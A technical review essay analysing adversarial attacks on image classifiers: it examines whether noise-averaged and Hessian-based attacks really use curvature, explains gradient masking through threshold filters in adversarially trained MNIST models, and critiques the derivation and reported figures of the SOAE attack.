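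### What averaging does to the Hessian

The averaging step causes a more serious difficulty, which a short calculation shows. For a smooth loss, the gradient at a shifted point is

∇L(x + d) = ∇L(x) + Hd + (terms with products of two or more coordinates of d)

Each coordinate of d has mean zero, so the average of Hd is zero. The average of dᵢdⱼ is zero when i and j differ and σ² when they are the same. What remains is

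E[∇L(x + d)] = ∇L(x) + (σ²/2) ∇(tr H) + terms in σ⁴ and higher

where tr H, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H and equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The gradient of the trace consists of third derivatives of the loss. Nothing in the formula points towards the top eigenvector.

Li and colleagues average the estimates to reduce variance, but this cancels the eigenvector they wanted to estimate, because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. If one round of power iteration from d gives an estimate v, a round from −d gives −v. Both estimates are equally good, and their average is zero.

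For example, suppose an input has one coordinate and the slope at offset t from it is 1 + 10t + 3t², so the slope at the input is 1 and the curvature there is 10. The slope is 2.03 at t = 0.1 and 0.03 at t = −0.1. The average of these is 1.03, and would be the same if the curvature were 1,000. Dividing the difference between the two slopes by the distance between the points gives the curvature, 2.00/0.2 = 10.

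The average of the gradients is also the gradient of an average loss:

L_σ(x) = E[L(x + d)]

So the attack does gradient ascent on L_σ, the loss averaged over Gaussian noise added to the input. This also holds for large σ and for ReLU networks, where a Taylor expansion is not valid across the borders at which the slope changes abruptly. If the loss is exactly quadratic, averaging only adds the constant (σ²/2) tr H, so the gradient does not change and, with an exact average, the attack takes the same steps as PGD.

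Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) had derived this expansion shortly before, in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, to study SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that influence a classification by averaging the gradients of a class score over noisy copies of the image. They found that, for a smooth score and many samples, this average equals the plain gradient plus terms in its even-order derivatives. The Hessian is the gradient's first derivative, so it drops out. They also analysed the variance of the noisy gradients, where the plain gradient drops out and the first term depends on the Hessian. For pixel i, this term is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i of H. The spread of the sampled gradients therefore contains information about the Hessian, but the attack keeps only their mean.

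SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient, although Seo and colleagues conclude otherwise because no term in their series represents smoothing. The whole series is the expansion of a Gaussian blur. If the gradient oscillates like sin(ωt), the terms add up to e^(−ω²σ²/2) times the original wave. The average keeps 96% of the oscillation's amplitude at ωσ = 0.3 and about 1% at ωσ = 3. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) also proves that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the gradient can change, and that a larger σ lowers the limit. This is a difficulty for the derivation, because the attack climbs a surface whose sharpest curvature has been blurred away.

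### What survives with a finite number of samples

With n samples, each coordinate of the mean shift d̄ has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the averaged gradient contains a random remainder Hd̄. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, this remainder has typical size |λ|σ/√n, so it is largest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, upwards or downwards.

The remainder can free an attack that is stuck. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gradient was (0.1, 0), the curvatures were 0 and 4, and PGD from the centre never left the first axis. With σ = 0.1, the averaged gradient at the starting point keeps a first component of 0.1, and its second component is random:

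| Samples per step | Typical size of the second component |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Exact average | 0 |

With 100 samples and a step of length 0.1, the first step typically moves the second coordinate by nearly 0.04. The slope in that coordinate then grows as the perturbation moves, so ordinary PGD steps complete the escape. More samples make the escape slower, and with the exact average PGD never escapes. A random starting point also lets PGD escape, without extra computation.

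If the gradient is exactly zero, as the derivation assumes, and the loss is quadratic, the averaged gradient is Hd̄. Averaging over more samples tends to make this vector shorter, but the attack rescales it to unit length, so a thousand samples give no better a direction than one. If the gradient is not zero, averaging moves the attack's direction back towards the ordinary gradient.

In that ideal case, where the gradient is zero, the one-sample version of the attack would come close to doing what the derivation describes. Within one linear piece of a ten-class ReLU network, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so Hd lies in the span of their eigenvectors for any starting direction d. If the top eigenvalue is four times as large as each of the other eight, a typical draw puts about half of the squared length of Hd on the top eigenvector, compared with about 1/3,072 for a random direction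 in 3,072 coordinates.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* also offers the informal explanation that the noise helps the perturbed input move out of a local maximum. That may be right, but it is a different mechanism, because no direction curves upwards at a local maximum, so moving along the top eigenvector gives no gain.

### The same update under other names

In February 2018, Wu, Zhu and colleagues had published nearly the same update in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They average gradients over Gaussian shifts and then take a sign step, which suits an ℓ∞ budget. They describe the method as maximising a smoothed loss, call it a variance-reduced attack and make no claim about second-order information.

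They wanted adversarial examples made on one model to also fool another, which is called transfer. They suspected that a model's gradient contains rapid local fluctuations that other models do not share. They compared two methods, each using 100 gradients per image, by making examples on a DenseNet-121 network and testing them on a ResNet-152 network. Plain iterative sign steps fooled the ResNet-152 50.1% of the time, while taking 20 gradient samples in each of five steps fooled it 80.6% of the time.

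Wu and colleagues also found that larger samples gave higher success rates at every budget they tried. If the random remainder Hd̄ were the useful part of the averaged gradient, larger samples should have lowered the success rate, so the benefit seems to come from the blurring, at least for transfer. This is indirect evidence about Li and colleagues' attack, which targets adversarially trained models whose parameters the attacker knows. Wu and colleagues also found that the best σ lay in the middle of the range, at about 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale for one network and 20 for another, because too little noise left the fluctuations in place and too much biased the gradient.

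*Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) likewise observes that averaging plain gradients over Gaussian noise amounts to attacking a smoothed classifier. The attack it proposes performed equally well with uniform noise.

In the 2018 version, Li and colleagues wrote that, for Gaussian noise, their attack is equivalent to expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT is a standard way to attack a classifier that randomly alters its inputs, in which the attacker averages the gradient over the same random alterations. Li and colleagues used the equivalence to argue that their own defence, which adds Gaussian noise, does not owe its measured robustness to gradients hidden by randomness. The argument is sensible, but the equivalence weakens the case for calling the attack second-order, because EOT needs only first derivatives. The workshop paper does not mention EOT.

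### The case for calling it second-order

Calling the attack second-order has some justification. The gradient at a shifted point includes the curvature term Hd, which a single gradient at x lacks. The blurred loss also contains (σ²/2) tr H, which pushes the attack towards regions where the loss curves upwards more strongly in total. Within a linear piece of a softmax classifier, the trace is close to zero where one class has nearly all the probability and tends to be larger where the probability is split between classes. The extra term can therefore move a perturbation towards uncertain regions when the plain gradient has almost vanished.

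This pull does not always change the direction of the step. With two classes and one linear piece, the loss depends on the input only through the difference between the two scores. Blurring then changes only the length of the gradient, which the attack discards. Any advantage the exact average has over PGD must come from a third class or from shifts that cross into other linear pieces.

A definition of "second-order" loose enough to include the attack would also include EOT and PGD with random starts, which also computes gradients at shifted points. It is more accurate to call the attack a first-order method on a smoothed loss, with noise that depends on curvature when n is small.

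An attacker can get actual curvature with a small change, by computing the gradients at x + ξd and x − ξd and subtracting them. This gives an estimate of Hd whether or not the gradient at x is zero. Scaling the result to unit length and using it as the next d gives a second round of power iteration. Each round takes two gradient computations, so ten rounds take as many as one step of the averaged attack with 20 samples.

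## What did that attack break, and does curvature explain it?

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack broke handwritten-digit classifiers that had been hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations. These models had looked robust against PGD under the same limit. The adversarial examples are real, but attacks that use no gradients also find them, and the way these networks process dark pixels explains PGD's failure better than curvature does.

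### The MNIST experiment

The results come from *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, in which Li and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change an image by up to 4.0 in ℓ2 or 0.3 in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker turn 16 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels from black to white, or raise 177 black pixels by 0.3 each.

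They tested four defences. The first was Mądry's method, which is ordinary adversarial training with PGD, and the second was TRADES. The third, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models. The fourth extends the third with domain adaptation, a family of methods for carrying a model over from one data distribution to another. The table shows the accuracy each defence kept after training on ℓ∞ examples.

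| Defence | ℓ2 PGD | New attack, ℓ2 | ℓ∞ PGD | New attack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES | 91.7% | 3.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Ensemble | 65.3% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| Domain adaptation | 63.6% | 64.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The first two rows contain the main finding. An evaluator who ran only ℓ2 PGD would have concluded that both models resist ℓ2 attacks, when they resist almost none.

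Li and colleagues also trained models on alternating ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial examples. The model trained with Mądry's method kept 73.2% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 18.3% under the new ℓ2 attack. The TRADES model kept 84.2% under the new attack but only 15.3% under ordinary ℓ∞ PGD.

### How far the advantage over PGD extends

The new attack had a large advantage only in some combinations of training and attack. When training and attack both used ℓ∞, it lowered accuracy by about one point more than PGD. When both used ℓ2, the extra drop was between 0.1 and 1.6 points for three of the defences and 10 points for TRADES. Against ℓ∞-trained ensemble models, it did slightly worse than PGD. Li and colleagues report that they did not see similar results on CIFAR-10, but they give no figures.

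The ℓ2 limit of 4.0 is large. Mądry and colleagues judged that perturbations of size 4.5 on MNIST are big enough to change the correct label. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the attack with a limit of 2.0, which left 41.04% accuracy. They give no PGD figure at that limit. They also don't name the model, though the misclassified images shown with the result come from TRADES.

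The PGD baseline may also have been weak. The paper's formula for PGD multiplies the raw gradient by a step size, while its formula for the new attack first scales the gradient to unit length. If the experiments followed these formulas, PGD took tiny steps wherever the gradient was tiny, and part of the new attack's advantage came from scaling the gradient. Scaling can't explain the whole advantage, because Mądry and colleagues scaled their ℓ2 steps, ran 100 of them, and still found few adversarial examples for their MNIST model at 4.5.

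Both attacks probably overestimate the robustness of the ℓ2-trained models. In three of the four defences, those models kept 96.6% to 98.9% accuracy under the new attack at a limit of 4.0. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on ℓ2 adversarial examples and attacked it at a limit of 2.0. The network classified only 71.8% of test images correctly against all their attacks. A model cannot be more robust at 4.0 than at 2.0, so if the higher accuracies were right, those models would have to be far more robust than this network. Training at the larger limit might explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

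### The degenerate global minimum

Li and colleagues explain their results by the "degenerate global minimum" that Tramèr and colleagues had described. Adversarial training only measures the loss on the perturbation that its own attack finds, so a model can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can be robust, or it can make the training attack fail:

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≪ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

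Here x_adv is the example found by the training attack. The minimum is global because the training loss is as low as it can go, and degenerate because strong adversarial examples remain. Tramèr and colleagues showed this for training on one-step attacks. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On a classifier trained on one-step examples, it reached only 7%.

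Li and colleagues extend this explanation to multi-step training, which they believe flattens the loss, and offer two pieces of evidence. First, their plot for the TRADES model shows short gradients under PGD and longer ones under the new attack. Second, PGD and the new attack perform alike on ensemble-trained models, whose training was designed to avoid the degenerate minimum.

The results for models trained only on ℓ∞ examples do not fit the definition well. The definition compares the training attack with the best attack within the same budget. In ℓ∞, the new attack found hardly anything that PGD had missed, so there is no sign that training left these models with weaknesses hidden from ℓ∞ PGD. The attack that fails is ℓ2 PGD, which played no part in their training. The model trained on mixed examples fits much better, because its training did include ℓ2 PGD examples, and the new ℓ2 attack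 lowered its accuracy by a further 55 points.

Flatness is not part of the original idea either, since the classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined had longer gradients than an ordinary one.

### Threshold filters and gradient masking

Several groups found the same weakness to ℓ2 perturbations without a second-order argument. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the ℓ∞ limit and used an attack that penalises the ℓ1 size of the perturbation. It produced adversarial examples with large changes to some pixels but little visible distortion. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reported that the ℓ2 perturbations needed to fool the model of Mądry and colleagues could be as small as those needed to fool undefended networks. Their paper appeared four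 months before the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues.

Schott and colleagues used decision-based attacks, which use only the model's predicted class. One of them, the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Another, the Pointwise Attack, adds salt-and-pepper noise until the model misclassifies the image, then resets pixels one at a time to their original values where the image stays misclassified. Neither attack computes a gradient or a Hessian.

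Tramèr and Boneh compared a strong PGD attack (100 steps and 40 restarts) with the Boundary Attack on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if it survived every ℓ2 attack, including a third that, like PGD, uses gradients.

| MNIST model | ℓ2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
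| Trained on ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained on the worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

PGD, a white-box attack, is stronger than the black-box attack on the undefended and ℓ2-trained models, as expected given its access to more information. On the ℓ∞-trained model, the black-box attack is stronger by 64 points. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks beating white-box ones as a warning sign of gradient masking.

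Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the first layer. In the ℓ∞-trained network, nearly all the filters in that layer have very small weights. Three have a single large weight, and each of these computes one of two functions of a pixel x, with α a positive constant:

ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7))

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, which never switches the first kind of filter on, and can lower a white pixel to no less than 0.7, which never switches the second kind off. The filters therefore remove most of the perturbation, and the model is robust in ℓ∞. The remaining loss surface is flat but smooth, so PGD can follow its gradient.

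An ℓ2 attacker can push a few black pixels well past 0.3 and activate their filters. But those filters have zero slope at the original image, so the gradient does not show which pixels to raise. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss between PGD's perturbation and the one found by a decision-based attack. The loss changed in steps, and the successful direction was perpendicular to the one PGD had explored.

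They also replied to Li and colleagues, arguing that small gradients cannot be the whole explanation. The same model has small gradients under an ℓ∞ attack, yet PGD appears to work nearly optimally there. The threshold filters explain both facts.

Mądry and colleagues later accepted much of this. In an early version of their paper, they said that the MNIST model had quite good ℓ2 accuracy even at 4.5. In a later version, they say that PGD overestimates this robustness, citing Li and colleagues and Schott and colleagues, and name threshold filters as a possible cause. They still maintain that the model resists ℓ2 attacks better than an ordinary one, but the difference was under three points in Tramèr and Boneh's test.

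### How far the two accounts agree

In both accounts, the adversarial examples exist, but PGD misses them because adversarial training has made the gradient near the image uninformative. Tramèr and Boneh's model trained on three norms also supports the broader claim that multi-step adversarial training can make adversarial examples harder for the training attack to find without removing them. The model learned threshold filters, and its accuracy was 75.7% under the kind of ℓ2 attack used in training but only 56.0% under all the ℓ2 attacks together.

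The plot of gradient lengths fits both accounts. While the filters are off, only the small weights contribute to the gradient, so it is short. Once an attack has switched some filters on, the large weights contribute too and the gradient gets longer. The ensemble results don't distinguish between the two accounts either, because PGD and the new attack should perform alike on any model whose gradients are informative.

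The accounts differ on what information the attacker lacked. In a ReLU network, it could not have been the curvature at the image. A filter that is switched off contributes nothing to the slopes of the class scores, and both the gradient and the Hessian within a linear piece are built from those slopes. An attacker with the exact Hessian at the original image could therefore detect the thresholds no better than PGD.

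Noise does reveal them. For example, a single filter ReLU(x − 0.3) has zero slope everywhere below 0.3, including at a black pixel, where x = 0. Averaged over Gaussian noise, the slope equals the probability that the noisy pixel exceeds 0.3. With σ = 0.1, that probability is about 0.1% at x = 0 and 16% once the attack has raised the pixel to 0.2. With σ = 0.3, it is already 16% at x = 0. The noise makes the filter's onset gradual, which gives gradient ascent a slope to follow below 0.3.

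This may also explain why random restarts helped PGD so little. A starting point drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.0 changes a typical pixel by about 0.07, and only about one start in a hundred raises any black pixel above 0.3. The averaged attack's gradient samples can fall outside the ball, and with σ = 0.2, each raises about 50 pixels above 0.3. At radius 4.0, the limit used in the main experiment, a random start raises about 14 pixels above 0.3, so restarts should help more there.

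Li and colleagues suggest that the attack had no similar effect on CIFAR-10 because the inputs have too many dimensions for training to reach even a degenerate minimum. The threshold account offers a simpler explanation. Pixels in photographs take values across the whole range, so no single threshold separates their original values from those an attacker can reach. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) reports thresholding filters in the early layers of ℓ∞-trained models generally, so these filters may be common even where they do not mask the gradient.

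### Experiments that would separate the explanations

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* compares the averaged attack only with PGD, so its results cannot show which ingredient mattered. The following tests on the same ℓ∞-trained MNIST model could, provided that each attack gets the same number of gradient computations and a well-chosen step size:

- **Paired noise.** For every shift d, the attacker also uses −d and averages the two gradients. The term Hd cancels exactly for any number of samples, while the smoothing remains. If accuracy still falls to zero, the attack does not need curvature.
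- **Differences instead of averages.** The attacker subtracts the two gradients to isolate the curvature. If this works with very small shifts, which stay below the thresholds, curvature at the image does matter.
- **PGD with restarts.** The attacker spends the whole computation on ordinary PGD from many random points. If this matches the averaged attack, random starting points are enough.
- **Different noise levels.** If thresholds are the obstacle, the attack should improve sharply once σ is large enough to carry pixels past 0.3.

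The first test is the most informative and requires only a small code change. The evidence so far favours smoothing, but it comes from the network's structure and from other attacks rather than from a direct comparison.

Masked gradients still lead evaluators to overestimate robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning for reading ballots, attacked a ResNet-20 network with a perturbation budget large enough to replace the whole image. Accuracy should have fallen to 0%, but one iterative gradient attack left it at 16%. The researchers responded by refining APGD, a first-order attack that adjusts its own step size, instead of using curvature.

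### Does adversarial training overfit to its norm?

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not norm-agnostic, meaning that a model trained against one norm is not robust against others. They hardly needed a new attack to show this, since ordinary ℓ∞ PGD reduced the accuracy of their ℓ2-trained models to between 0% and 19.7%. The two budgets also cover different perturbations. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on 784 pixels allows an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, more than twice the length used in ℓ2 training, while an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 allows single pixels to change completely.

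The conclusion holds beyond MNIST, and without gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on ℓ∞ examples with a budget of 4/255. It kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. Gradient attacks reduced accuracy far more than the Pointwise Attack, which left it at 52.7%, so gradient masking was not hiding the weakness. Robustness transferred better in the other direction, as a network trained on ℓ1 examples kept 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh cite a study by Kang and colleagues that found the same lack of transfer between norms on ImageNet.

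Schott and colleagues call this overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh consider the term somewhat unfair, because the model of Mądry and colleagues does what it was trained to do. They also prove that in some tasks no model can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In their example, an input has one coordinate that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many noisy coordinates that are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that relies on the first coordinate resists small ℓ∞ changes, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip that coordinate. A classifier that adds up the other coordinates resists the ℓ1 attacker, but a tiny ℓ∞ shift to all of them reverses the sign of their sum. For suitable budgets, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The proof does not cover real images, which may behave differently.

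Training on several norms at once helps, but the resulting model doesn't match models trained separately for each norm. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on all the adversarial examples for each image and on only the worst one. On CIFAR-10, the second method gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker free to choose between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The ceiling, if one model could match the separately trained ones, was 66.2%. On MNIST with three norms, the same method gave 52.4% against a ceiling of 71.8%, and masked gradients account for part of that shortfall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) tested both methods on MNIST and also often found masked gradients, and its results depended heavily on the training settings.

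Li and colleagues recommend ensemble adversarial training as standard, because the ℓ∞-trained ensemble model kept about 65% accuracy under both ℓ2 attacks. They did not run a decision-based attack on it, so that figure may be too high as well. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) found that gradient-based ℓ2 attacks do especially badly on ℓ∞-trained models, so a gradient-free check matters most for these models.

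## Do attacks that use the Hessian more directly beat strong first-order attacks?

Published comparisons don't reliably show that attacks using the Hessian more directly beat strong first-order attacks. Attacks that compute Hessian-vector products often lower accuracy slightly more per step, but each step requires as much computation as several gradients, and first-order attacks can use that computation to take more steps. One attack, SOAE, reportedly beats the standard test, AutoAttack, on most adversarially trained models, but its derivation contains errors and some of its published figures are hard to reconcile.

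### The trust-region attack

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, wanted to find small adversarial perturbations quickly. Their attack lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of one chosen wrong class. It works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, divide the margin by the length of its gradient. This estimates the distance to the border with that class. Choose the nearest class.
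2. Build a quadratic model of how the margin changes around the current point, from its gradient and Hessian.
3. Find the step that lowers this model most within a small radius.
4. Take the step, and divide the actual change in the margin by the predicted change. If the ratio is above 0.9, enlarge the radius; if it is below 0.5, shrink it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model predicts a wrong class.

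In step 3, Yao and colleagues use the Lanczos algorithm to solve the trust-region problem described earlier. This is a sounder use of curvature than a Newton step, because the solution favours directions in which the curvature helps the attacker.

Most of the paper's experiments, though, don't use the Hessian. The margin is computed without the softmax, so unlike the loss, it has no curvature within each linear piece of a ReLU network. The main results therefore come from a first-order attack, which needed perturbations about as small as those of the optimisation-based Carlini-Wagner attack and ran up to 37 times faster.

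To test whether using the Hessian helps, Yao and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation function, in two CIFAR-10 networks. They ran both versions of the attack with the same fixed radius. The table shows the accuracy of one of the networks, a variant of AlexNet, after each attack.

| Steps | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 2 | 28.17% | 26.97% |
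| 3 | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 5 | 2.61% | 1.79% |
| 10 | 0.46% | 0.44% |

The Hessian helps a little at each step count, but second-order steps take more computation. Each one needs a gradient and at least one Hessian-vector product, so it takes at least about as much computation as two first-order steps. Five second-order steps leave 1.79% accuracy, while ten first-order steps leave 0.46%. On the other network, the figures are 7.39% and 0.27%. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their second-order attack takes much more computation.

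Largely the same researchers had tried Newton-type attacks ten months earlier, in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. These attacks did well on MNIST but were weaker than gradient attacks in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments. The paper offers two explanations: the Hessian's low rank caused numerical problems for the solver, and moving toward the decision boundary works better than simply raising the loss.

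### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- **APGD with the cross-entropy loss.** This is PGD with momentum and a step size that adjusts itself. When progress stalls, the attack halves the step and continues from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD.** This version aims at one wrong class at a time and uses a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio.
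- **Targeted FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It repeatedly approximates the border between two classes by a flat surface and steps towards it.
- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The difference-of-logits ratio deals with a common weakness of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form it is

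−(z_y − largest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If a network multiplies all its scores by ten, its predictions stay the same, but the cross-entropy loss on a confident prediction can become so small that its gradient is useless. The ratio does not change.

AutoAttack became the standard partly because it has no settings to tune. A researcher testing a new defence cannot accidentally weaken the attack with a bad step size, and results from different papers are comparable. AutoAttack's four parts, none of which computes a Hessian, also fail in different ways, so Square Attack may still break a defence that hides its gradients. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its default test and also accepts lower robust accuracies from other attacks.

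It still gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that bound can be loose. Croce and colleagues found this when they reran one part of it with more random starts.

### The Krylov-subspace attack, step by step

In *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose perturbing an image along H⁻¹g, the Newton step with its sign reversed. They call the resulting images second-order adversarial examples (SOAEs), a name also used for the attack.

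Computing H⁻¹ directly is impractical for images. SOAE instead looks for a vector δ that makes Hδ close to g, using only Hessian-vector products. It searches a Krylov subspace, which consists of all the combinations of a starting vector and the vectors produced by applying H to it again and again. The solver is a standard one called GMRES, the generalised minimum residual method. One iteration of the attack goes as follows:

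1. Compute the gradient g at the current image, and take g itself as the first guess for H⁻¹g.
2. Estimate Hg from the difference between two gradients at points a small distance apart, set by a number η. The error of the first guess is g − Hg.
3. Scale this error to unit length to get the first basis vector.
4. Apply H to the newest basis vector, remove the parts that lie along earlier basis vectors, and scale what remains to unit length. This gives the next basis vector.
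5. Find the combination of the first guess and the basis vectors that makes the length of g − Hδ as small as possible. With m basis vectors, this is a small least-squares problem with m unknowns.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the remaining error, as a fraction of the initial error, is below a threshold τ.
7. Add a multiple of δ to the image and clip the result to the budget.

The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new image and starts again.

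### The reported results

Qian and colleagues trained several networks and attacked them under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They compared SOAE with 20-step PGD, AutoAttack and an attack by Li and colleagues. The code for Li's attack was not public, so they reimplemented it from the published description. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 under attack. SOAR is a defence that penalises a second-order estimate of the loss increase.

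| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack | Li attack, rewritten | SOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 45.08% | 35.45% |
| SOAE examples | 54.72% | 45.98% | 47.73% | 49.27% |

SOAE lowers the PGD-trained model's accuracy by 2.4 points more than AutoAttack does. The reported advantage is larger on ImageNet-100, where a PGD-trained ResNet18 kept 48.66% accuracy under AutoAttack and 40.31% under SOAE.

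The SOAR model is the clearest counterexample. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 19.66%, so evaluating with SOAE alone would overestimate its robustness by more than 15 percentage points. AutoAttack also beats SOAE on the model trained with SOAE examples, although Qian and colleagues name only the SOAR models as exceptions on CIFAR-10.

The SOAR result also suggests a limit on how much curvature can help an attack. SOAE computes its Hessian-vector products from differences between the model's gradients, so if a defence makes those gradients misleading, the products are likely to be misleading too. A different loss or a gradient-free search gives the attacker information that doesn't depend on those gradients.

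The paper does not report how many images survive both SOAE and AutoAttack, so it is unclear whether SOAE breaks images that AutoAttack misses. If it does, SOAE could be a useful addition even where it is weaker.

### Errors in the derivation

SOAE's derivation seeks the maximum of the quadratic model of the loss within the budget, which is a trust-region problem. Setting the model's slope to zero gives δ = −H⁻¹g, but Qian and colleagues write δ = H⁻¹g. With positive curvatures the reversed sign makes the step point uphill, but H⁻¹g favours the directions of least curvature, as the earlier comparison with the gradient step showed. Neither formula solves the trust-region problem.

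Suppose the gradient is g = (1, 1), the Hessian H has curvatures of 1 and 4 in the two coordinates, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The solver starts with g as its guess, and the error is g − Hg = (0, −3). The first basis vector is therefore (0, −1), and adding 0.75 times this vector to the guess gives (1, 0.25), which is exactly H⁻¹g. This reduces the component in the direction of greatest upward curvature. When both are scaled to the budget, the first guess gains 2.66 in the quadratic model and the final answer gains 1.80, so the attacker would have done better to keep the gradient.

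Qian and colleagues also justify using GMRES by saying that the Hessian is non-symmetric. But the Hessian of any twice continuously differentiable function is symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter. (Finite differences can break the symmetry slightly, but they don't give that reason.) The mistake doesn't change the direction of the attack, but it wastes memory. GMRES stores every basis vector, while MINRES, a comparable solver for symmetric matrices, needs only the last few. They state that SOAE needs no extra storage, but with its largest recommended subspace for 224 by 224 pixel images, the basis vectors alone would take about 800 megabytes per image in single precision.

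The paper also claims to prove that SOAE is superior to PGD. Its proof bounds the gap between the loss that SOAE reaches and the highest loss within the budget:

gap ≤ 2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3

where M limits the third derivatives. The argument uses only the fact that SOAE's perturbation stays within the budget. The same bound therefore holds for PGD, for random noise and for no perturbation at all, and it cannot rank them. A perturbation that really maximised the quadratic model would satisfy a much stronger bound, with only the last term.

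### The size of the subspace and other figures

The number of basis vectors, m, determines most of the computation required. The paper states that m = 15 is enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its table includes only larger values of m.

| Data | Loosest threshold, τ = 0.1 | Recommended range of τ | Strictest threshold, τ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 | 43–71 | 152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 65–117 | 243 |
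| ImageNet | 221 | 746–1,324 | 2,196 |

All these numbers are surprisingly high for ReLU networks. Within one linear piece of a ten-class network, the Hessian has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and the gradient lies in the span of their eigenvectors, so in exact arithmetic the solver would need at most nine basis vectors. The additional vectors must have another cause, such as borders between linear pieces or numerical error.

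Numerical error is a plausible source because Qian and colleagues recommend an η of at most 0.00001. A step of 0.00001 along a unit vector in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00000018. In single precision, the usual setting for neural networks, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00000006 apart. The change is only about three times that gap, so rounding may distort the estimated curvature. Yet Qian and colleagues report that larger values of η work worse, and that at η = 0.01 most of the perturbed images no longer fool the model.

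Other figures also raise doubts:

- The SOAR-trained ResNet18 has the same clean accuracy (87.95%) and the same accuracy under PGD (56.06%) on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is very unlikely that both would match to two decimal places on different data.
- The PGD-trained ResNet18 classified only 86.34% of clean MNIST digits correctly, and 55.89% under PGD at 8/255. Li and colleagues' much smaller network kept 92.5% under PGD at 0.3, nearly ten times the budget.
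- The paper measures image distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. FGSM at 8/255 changes almost every pixel by 8 grey levels, which gives about 30 decibels by the paper's formula, but the table gives 74.70 on CIFAR-10.

An earlier preprint, *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022), contains the same accuracy tables. The two papers therefore report one set of experiments, and the later one is not an independent replication.

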